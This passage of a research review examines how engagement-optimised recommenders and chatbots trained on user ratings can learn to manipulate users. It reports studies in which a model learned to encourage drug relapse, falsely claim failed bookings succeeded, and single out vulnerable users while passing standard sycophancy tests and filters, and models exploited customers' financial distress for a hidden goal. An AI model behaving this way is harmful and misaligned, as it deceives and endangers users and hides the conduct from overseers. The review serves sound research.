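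Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the answers to every prompt are disempowering, and the preference model picks one of four sampled answers. If it always ranked disempowering answers below the others, it would pick one only when all four were disempowering, which happens 2.6% of the time. If it always ranked them above the others, it would pick one 87% of the time. If its rankings were unrelated to disempowerment, the figure would stay at 40%.

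In the real test, the rate of disempowering answers stayed close to where it started, however many answers the preference model chose from. The preference model therefore didn't show the apparent preference for such answers found in the thumbs ratings, but it also did little to correct a model that already gave them. The prompts were artificial, and the judging model was inconsistent, sometimes treating identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase such as "but you know best". Picking the best of 32 answers is also fairly mild optimisation, so a slight preference might appear only under heavier training.

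### Experiments on people in a conflict

Nobody knows how the users in these logs would have rated a different answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which 2,405 Americans were randomly assigned to an approving or a disapproving answer.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the forum had judged that the person was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either defended the behaviour or agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI.

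In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, for eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite of all three.

Afterwards, participants rated how much they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. They also rated the reply. The table shows the estimated effect of an approving reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales (the trust scales run from 0 to 7).

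| Outcome | Imagined dispute, style varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
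| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In every experiment, the effects on repair and on approval went in opposite directions. Both effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, probably because they knew more about what had happened and had already made up their minds. If you picked one random participant who had talked to the approving chatbot and one who had talked to the disapproving chatbot, the first would give their chatbot the higher quality rating about 59% of the time, by a rough calculation from the published margins of error. The advantage is modest, but a reward model trained on many such ratings could easily learn it.

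Cheng and colleagues found that participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Some also described the approving chatbot as fair or objective. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of warning with no label, and found that warnings changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

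It is less clear whether the approving answers left anyone worse off. In the imagined disputes, the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, so an apology was presumably due. In the live chats, no outsider judged who was at fault. If the disapproving chatbot persuaded a participant who had done nothing wrong to apologise, that participant may have received the worse advice. The experiment also measured intentions a few minutes after a single conversation. Nobody checked who later apologised or went back to the chatbot.

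### A neutral chatbot, and three weeks of conversations

The comparison in these experiments was also extreme, because both chatbots took a side. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people often read neutral replies as mild approval. So some of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot, though Cheng and Lee also worked on this study, so it is not a fully independent check. In an experiment with 1,099 people, each participant had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in the conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. These outcomes differ from willingness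 to apologise, but the result is a reason for caution about how much harm comes from approval itself.

The same researchers ran a longer trial with 1,364 Americans. They assigned each participant a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The topics involved possibly unwise choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help somebody, so that uncritical agreement could do some harm.

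Participants found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the others, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to follow its advice. But those who used it showed no more intellectual humility than the neutral group and felt no better understood by other people. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. The two groups did not differ in time spent with other people or in general emotional well-being.

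The lower satisfaction is the only sign in these results that people became worse off, and it is a small difference on a measure that the researchers had labelled exploratory. People in the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this comparison may have made ordinary company seem less rewarding. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the difference would grow or fade. The trial shows more firmly that higher ratings for helpfulness can come without any measurable benefit. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained chatbot use, and neither found a lasting improvement in well-being.

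In a further experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up would not distinguish between these two reasons, although the difference matters to somebody deciding whether to leave her job.

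### When people want to defer

Some of these users may have known what they wanted. Sharma and colleagues accept that their results could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and they don't consider deference harmful in itself. Patients rely on doctors, for example, and few people mind losing the ability to navigate by the stars now that they have GPS.

Their measure of potential therefore includes conversations that may have done some good. If a woman repeatedly asks whether to leave a violent partner, and the chatbot keeps telling her to go, the conversation could count as having severe potential for distorted judgement. Her thumbs-up might still be right, both at the time and ten years later. Likewise, someone who struggles to write in a second language may be glad to send the chatbot's draft word for word.

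If users regretted deferring to a chatbot, that would be good evidence that deferring was a mistake, but a transcript that shows no regret is only weak evidence that they were right to defer. Sharma and colleagues did not interview users or follow them across several conversations, though they recommend doing both. Users' wish to defer is a better justification for high ratings of moral advice and drafted messages than of answers that support false beliefs, because someone who asks a chatbot whether her colleagues are spying on her presumably wants the true answer.

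## Can a system learn to influence its users in order to score better?

A system whose objective includes future scores can gain by changing its users, if the changed users score it more highly. For example, once a chatbot has convinced someone that her colleagues are spying on her, she may give a higher rating to the next answer that confirms it.

Suppose a feed shows a user one item in each of three rounds. She clicks item X with probability 0.5 every time. She clicks item Y with probability 0.4 the first time she sees it, but seeing it shifts her taste, and from then on the probability is 0.8.

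| Item shown | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Y every time | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

A short-sighted learner, which counts only the next click, picks X. A planner, which adds up all three rounds, picks Y. The planner doesn't have to give the future much weight. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, Y is the better choice when

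0.4 + 0.8γ + 0.8γ² > 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ²

which is true for any γ above about 0.26. The expected clicks don't tell us whether the change is good for her. Y could be a composer whose music takes some getting used to, or it could be a series of betting tips.

The feeds described so far mostly focus on the short term, because their models predict how people will react to the next batch of posts. But *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing use of reinforcement learning to increase long-term engagement, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

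### A recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for when a recommender manipulates people's opinions to get more engagement later. In their diagram of the possible causes of a click, a recommendation can lead directly to clicks and reward, as the designers intended, or it can change the user's interests and, through them, her later clicks. A system can learn to use this second path without explicitly modelling her interests, because it only has to learn which sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks.

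One experiment used a simulated recommender that offered 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Each article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each choice.

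With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent about the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. This polarised them, so the recommender could then return to left-wing articles and get more clicks than before. It used user tampering on every user except the centrist.

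A rough calculation shows how this increases clicks. Thirty left-wing articles with a 40% chance of a click produce 12 clicks on average. Suppose that showing eight right-wing articles first raises that chance to 75% (the number eight is invented). Those eight produce 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 articles produce 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and use a polarising effect, if the effect exists and using it raises the algorithm's score. It is not evidence that opposing articles polarise real people by this much, because Kasirzadeh and Evans put the effect in themselves, in a form they call greatly simplified. The recommender also had an easier task than a real one, since it could start again with the same five users as often as it needed.

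### How selection can bring the incentive back

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the obvious remedy, keeping the system short-sighted, can fail. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the score. The incentive is revealed to a learner that would pick up the behaviour given unlimited training, and hidden from one that would not.

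One test by Krueger and colleagues is a game in which an agent cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting always earns the agent half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to its score in the next round. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 per round, and one that always defects scores −0.5. The researchers rewarded agents only for the current round, so the agents should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

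The researchers then kept the reward for each round the same but added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Cooperation now often spread, especially in large populations. A learner that cooperated in the previous round starts the current one with an extra point, so it tends to do well when scores are compared.

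A company can also select for influence over its users when it chooses between versions of its feed. Suppose it trains two short-sighted models. One shows item X, and the other shows item Y because it overestimates Y's appeal. The model that shows X wins a one-round A/B test by 0.5 clicks to 0.4, but the model that shows Y wins a three-round test by 2.0 to 1.5. After the longer test, the company would launch the model that changed its users' taste, even though neither model plans ahead. The shorter test avoids this, but longer tests are the usual way to catch changes that bring quick clicks and slowly drive people away.

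Krueger and colleagues saw a similar effect in a toy news service. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. When the researchers used population-based training to select the models that best predicted clicks from a group of 20, accuracy rose faster than without selection. But users' interests also shifted faster and further, and the audience narrowed more quickly, typically to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. The researchers had built these shifts into the service, so the finding is only that selection increased them.

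A remedy called context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner comes next. It worked well in the simple games but not in the news service.

### Measuring and penalising changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues propose estimating a recommender's effect on people's preferences before launching it. They train a model on logs of what an earlier recommender offered and what users chose. The model infers from a user's history the preferences that would explain her next choice. Engineers can then simulate how she would respond to a new recommender. They give the model the new recommender's offers, add the model's predicted choice to her history, and repeat.

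Someone still has to decide which changes in users' preferences are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues name two reference points that they consider fairly safe and treat large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define bad changes. One is the preferences users had at the start. The other is the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations, which stands in for how tastes change "naturally". The penalised recommender maximises the sum of engagement under users' current preferences and the value of the same items under each reference point.

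The table shows the results for simulated users. (The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Planner, no penalty | Planner, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Preferences at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
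| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the planner got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that were worth nothing to them by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed preferences in the same direction, though less strongly. The penalised planner's high total is expected, since it was trained to maximise that total. Its engagement is more informative, and was about 30% lower than that of the planner without a penalty and about 8% lower than that of the short-sighted recommender.

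Those results assume perfect knowledge of how users' preferences change. When Carroll and colleagues used the model learned from logs instead, it overestimated the unpenalised planner's total as 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. But it still ranked the penalised planner above the unpenalised one. They designed the simulation so that manipulation would raise the score, by making users with certain tastes more predictable, and they caution that this needn't be true of every real service.

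### Why it is hard to say which changes are wrong

Random recommendations are not obviously neutral. In the simulation, they also moved users' preferences, away from where the planner was pushing them. Users' starting preferences are no better as a standard, because people are supposed to learn. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons. A system that judged everything by her old tastes would keep showing her too little political content.

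The user's later preferences can't settle the matter either. Someone who comes to love opera after a year of watching clips will probably be glad of the change, but someone who comes to love gambling may be glad too. If later approval were enough, any change would be justified as long as it made the user approve of it.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, suggest looking at two other kinds of preference. The first is meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. For example, a person may have racist instincts and wish that she didn't. The second is preferences about how tastes are formed. People may accept a change that comes from practice or argument but reject the same change if it comes from a technique they couldn't notice.

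This explains why hidden influence seems worse than open persuasion, but it is hard to turn into a number for a recommender to optimise. Click logs contain hardly any information about meta-preferences, which a feed could also change. Asking what a user would endorse doesn't avoid the problem. Franklin and colleagues object that this standard already assumes a meta-preference for calm reflection, while some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are more emotional.

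Krueger and colleagues avoid part of the problem by trying to hide the incentive to change people, without adding an incentive to keep them as they are. Users could then still change their minds when they met a good argument. But a system can change people without any incentive to do so. It could show Y a few times while exploring, detect that the user now clicks it more than X, and keep showing it.

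### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to exploit the people who rate it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. In each round, Llama talked to users played by a language model, which also rated Llama's messages from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.

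The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the model with KTO, the method that learns from single ratings, and used the new version for the next round of conversations. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They used four settings and about 128,000 different opening situations.

| Setting | What tended to earn a high rating | What the model learned |
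|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or taking drugs | Supporting the urge | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Getting the user to try it, since she then enjoyed it | To play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
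| Politics: the user's question reveals her views | Agreeing with her | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction wondered about selling medicine from work to pay for more tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed. Before training, the model had almost always behaved acceptably, except in some of the advice conversations and in a tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the method could find better-rated answers only by random sampling. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

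The advice setting is the closest to the example of X and Y, because the model's message changes what the user does, which raises her later rating. Each therapy and politics conversation was a single exchange with a user who already wanted approval. Williams and colleagues therefore call this "feedback gaming" and would reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and didn't make the model much more harmful than the short conversations had. Their experiments are thus better evidence that a model can learn to exploit existing weaknesses than that it can learn to create new preferences over time.

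#### When only 2% of users can be exploited

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward sound advice, while a minority still rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model's input included notes about each user, which described those in this exploitable minority as, for example, gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

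Some invented ratings show how this can happen. Suppose that 2% of users are exploitable and rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 7.94, and one that encourages only the exploitable users averages 8.02. A developer who watches the average will hardly notice the difference. Among the exploitable users, though, encouragement is rated 4 points higher than sound advice, which is a clear training signal if there are enough examples.

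The model also learned to target exploitable users when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In further tests, half the users were exploitable, and the only difference in the notes was that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target them faster than when the notes described them as gullible. In another version, nothing at the start of the conversation distinguished the two groups, so the model could only tell them apart from what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

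#### Two remedies and the tests that missed the problem

One attempted remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This made little difference in the therapy setting, even when the examples were up to 75% of the data.

The other was to have GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed much of this subtler behaviour, even though its input showed that the tool had failed and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed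 most of the harmful examples, but the model became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that were left.

Williams and colleagues also ran two standard tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Their most harmful models often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were exploitable, the scores did not differ. The added safety examples improved some scores while the harmful behaviour continued, which could give a developer false confidence.

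The behaviour carried over to new situations, so the model had not just memorised the ones it was trained on. For instance, the model trained to give risky advice also made false claims about bookings. The standard tests missed the behaviour because they didn't include the kinds of user and situation that triggered it. A developer could look for it by checking the model's answers to the training prompts, but outsiders normally don't have those.

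### Would real users teach the same lesson?

The most serious objection to these experiments is that Williams and colleagues wrote the exploitable feedback into their simulated users. They acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic, since the booking tool always fails and risky choices always turn out well. They reply that only a small minority of users need to give such feedback for a system to learn to exploit it.

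This is a good answer to doubts about how common such users are, but a weaker one to doubts about the rest of the training. Some Claude users thanked the chatbot for confirming false beliefs, which suggests that such users exist. But an eighth of conversations in the simulation produced a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the hearts that Meta trained on are far rarer. Meta's other rewards could also outweigh a signal from a few vulnerable people. The experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so in a commercial product.

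Williams and colleagues avoided training on real users because of the cost and ethical problems. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on ratings from real people taught models to mislead their evaluators on factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were not the models' own users, so the models had no personal details to exploit.

They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on users' reactions, including Chai's. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are few such cases and no comparison with similar apps trained differently.

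#### Newer models with a hidden goal

Newer models can also use what people reveal about themselves, at least when a company's instructions give them a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models the role of a company's customer assistant. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they found which of two options a model normally recommended, then told it to get the customer to choose the other one. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 trials without the hidden goal, but when given that goal, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

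Fourteen of the 15 models followed such instructions, and 12 used customers' distress or lack of money to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies. Among the nine open models, customers who mentioned financial strain were exploited more often than those who said money was no problem, and giving the model a hidden goal raised the rate by 10.4 percentage points more for the first group than for the second. The corresponding figure for distress was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew a lot.

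These models got the goal from an instruction rather than from ratings, so the study doesn't repeat the experiment by Williams and colleagues, but it does show that many recent models have the skill that such training could reinforce. It also helps to explain why filtering is difficult. When Jiang and colleagues asked language models without special training to recognise the exploitative replies, the models were right at most 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

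Jiang and colleagues describe a recent experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which participants took advice from versions of GPT-4o with a hidden objective. The participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Training on ratings like these would do little to discourage the manipulation.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how much it changes what people believe and do. Jiang and colleagues summarise research with 10,101 participants in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how successful it was.

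### Incentive, behaviour and intention

An incentive to influence users depends on how the system is scored and how users react. The incentive can exist before any training, and the system may never learn to act on it.

To find out whether a system has learned to influence its users for a better score, Kasirzadeh and Evans compare it with a hypothetical one trained the same way in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone's preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real system is exploiting user tampering. A simulation can include both worlds, but a company can observe only the real one. For example, switching on X's algorithm changed some people's opinions, but that doesn't show whether the ranking had learned to benefit from such changes or caused them as a side effect.

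Intention is even harder to establish. Williams and colleagues asked a model from the therapy setting to write down its reasoning before it replied. One user had gone three days without methamphetamine and was afraid that exhaustion would make him lose his job. The model wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", then told him to take a small dose. More often, the model's written reasoning was that the harmful advice was for the user's own good.

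This is uncertain evidence that the model planned to manipulate him, even though it looks like a plan. The researchers had told the model to keep looking for deeper motives until it reached the root, and it hadn't written out any reasoning during training. Other studies have found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer. Williams and colleagues suggest that training had taught the model to justify whatever had earned high ratings, and they leave open whether it intended to manipulate anyone.

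The targeting can be tested without relying on the written reasoning. The researchers kept the man and his message the same, but replaced the notes about his dependence on the chatbot with notes that he was willing to examine his addiction. This time the model warned him against relapsing and offered to help him get through the week without the drug.

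## Can a better target or a better process keep the system on what people want?

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tested with simulated users kept the same target, so the model kept learning to earn high ratings. A company can also choose a different target, let users steer the system, or stop using some of their reactions as a reward.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports what people at large platforms have learned from trying targets other than engagement. It is the published record of the 18-expert workshop that Milli and colleagues cite, and it backs some claims with public evidence and others with only the participants' word. Several platforms had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the service and came back less often. Companies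 therefore tend to add other signals to predicted engagement instead of replacing it.

### Predicted survey answers

Companies other than YouTube also rank partly by predicted survey answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did so, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, calls the practice "far from pervasive".

The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, the post with the best prediction out of 100 would be about 0.5 standard deviations better than average in the user's judgement, compared with 2.5 if the predictions were perfect.

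One reason is that few people answer. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5% of views and draws a response less than 2% of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. In ordinary training, clicks and viewing time would swamp these answers. Kuaishou's engineers gave the answers a small, separate set of parameters, then used a pairwise loss like RLHI's to train the main ranking model to favour videos that viewers had called satisfying.

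In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about 0.5% in both. Li and colleagues conclude that the method brings sustained value to users, but a week is too short to show that. The question appears only after a viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so people who skip a video at once never see it.

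Meta's survey did cover skipped videos. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted who would come back the next day raised the model's accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding users' answers about whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests made no significant difference.

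Meta then ranked posts higher if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76%, and lower if it was below 38%. Over 14 days, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.4%, while sessions per user rose by 0.03%. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that these results don't establish that users benefit in the longer term. The question presumably predicted return visits so well because it was about returning. Someone who opens the app every night against her better judgement could truthfully answer "very likely". The drop in complaints is better evidence that people got more of what they wanted.

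Small changes in wording matter, too. Participants in the workshop said it was hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" was too low a bar to separate good posts from very good ones. Companies can also choose a question because of the answers people give to it, and several platforms had tried different wordings until the answers matched quality measures they already used. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can then use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial decision to demote something. The results may still be good. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But when a company chooses a question to match its existing measures, the answers are no longer independent evidence that users agree with the company.

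### Return visits

According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), an essay on how platforms rank content, the people who run platforms care most about long-run retention (whether users keep coming back) and would give up a good deal of engagement to improve it.

The best evidence for a longer horizon comes from a Facebook experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking, mainly those that demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were more active than everyone else, seeing about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active. A typical launch test lasts only one or two weeks, so its results would have favoured removing the terms.

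Most companies can't wait two years for each decision, so they look for earlier signs. Pinterest, where people save pictures and links called Pins, trained a model to predict which saved Pins a user would go back to. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test with around 12 million users in each group, in which clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. A person who returns to a saved recipe probably has a use for it, so momentary curiosity is less likely to produce this signal.

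Retention fails as a target for the habit-forming apps that Allcott and colleagues studied, because an unwanted visit counts as much as a welcome one. A longer test can also favour a version that has changed its users' tastes, as in the example of items X and Y. It is also hard to work out which actions lead to retention. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and ordinary logs are hard to interpret because people who comment a lot differ from those who don't in many other ways.

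### Weights and hard limits

A company with several objectives can add them up with weights, or maximise one while keeping another within a limit. The two methods can give opposite results, as in the invented example below. The weighted score is engagement minus four times predicted harm. The limit excludes any post with predicted harm above 0.5 and ranks the rest by engagement.

| Post | Engagement | Predicted harm | Weighted score | Place with the limit |
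|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Second |
| B | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Excluded |
| C | 2.0 | 0.49 | 0.04 | First |

With weights, enough engagement can make up for any amount of harm, so B ranks first. The limit excludes B but ranks C first, because harm just below the limit doesn't lower its rank. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts attract more engagement the closer they come to the line of what Facebook allows, even when people say afterwards that they didn't like them. A limit alone may therefore fill a feed with posts that only just pass. Using both weights and a limit would exclude B and rank A ahead of C.

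Limits can also protect people whose experience is hidden by an average. Cunningham and colleagues mention a proposed change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce unhealthy content for the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than for the average user. Both methods still depend on the model that predicts harm, and somebody has to choose the weight or the limit.

### Approval from both sides

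Cross-divide ranking, also called bridging-based ranking, favours posts liked by people who usually disagree. Suppose Democrats rate one post 5 out of 5 and Republicans rate it 2, while both give another post 3. The first post has the higher average, but the second ranks higher if the feed uses each post's lower rating.

In an internal study from 2020, Facebook found that comments with approval from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those with approval from one side. Twitter used the same principle to select among the notes users write to correct misleading tweets, and its researchers found that the selected notes were more helpful and more accurate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also describes Sparkable, a small non-profit platform that promotes posts rated highly by users who have previously disagreed.

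This makes it harder to succeed by insulting the other side, but broad approval is still only a proxy for quality. An accurate post about a fact that one party rejects will rank below a pleasant post about dogs. The method also requires defining the divide between groups, which is easier in a country with two main parties than in one with eight.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested cross-divide ranking and several alternatives on real feeds during the 2024 American election. They selected three rankings through a competition with expert judges and added two of their own. The experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 participants who used at least one of these platforms on a desktop computer.

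A browser extension sent each participant's feed to the researchers' server, which altered it or, for the control group, sent it back unchanged. The server always took half a second to respond, so differences in speed couldn't affect the results. Each ranking had roughly 1,300 to 1,450 participants, and the control group had about 2,700.

The main outcome was an index of affective polarisation. It combined how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends from each. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

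| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties | Not significant |
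| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which would undo roughly two and a half years of its long-term rise in the United States. It narrowed partly because participants became warmer towards the other party and partly because they became cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 points with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the earlier figure covered only feelings about the opposing party.

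All five rankings moved the index in the same direction, but they shared one control group, so this is weaker support than five separate experiments would give. The differences between the rankings were also too small to show which works best. For instance, one of the two bridging rankings had a significant effect and the other didn't, and demoting toxic posts may or may not explain why.

#### Time, experience and the outcomes that did not change

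Across all the rankings, participants spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Most of the rankings seemed to follow this pattern. The exception was Diverse Approval, where time on X fell significantly and time on the other two platforms did not change significantly. Nobody knows why X differed. The claim in the paper's subtitle of less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement" fits X better than Facebook or Reddit, although all the changes were small.

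Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues asked them whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had an experience that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The index combining their answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations. It fell most under Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064), while the ranking that also demoted toxic posts had no significant effect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary for general readers, suggests that more news about the other side may be depressing. It adds that the team had little chance to test the rankings on users beforehand.

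The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other party's support for it. Knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even with Add News, which the researchers designed to improve it. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

Add News thus made people a little less polarised but also a little less happy with their feeds. The surveys didn't cover whether people would accept that exchange.

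#### What a desktop extension cannot test

Most people use social media mainly on their phones, where the extension didn't work, so participants still saw the ordinary ranking for much of the day. This probably made the effects smaller. The extension also recorded time only in the browser, so it would have missed any switch from the computer to the phone.

The length of exposure also varied. The two bridging rankings began in early September. The other three began a month later, or on 21 October for Facebook, so they had been running for about three months by the final survey in January. Only 3,739 people answered that survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

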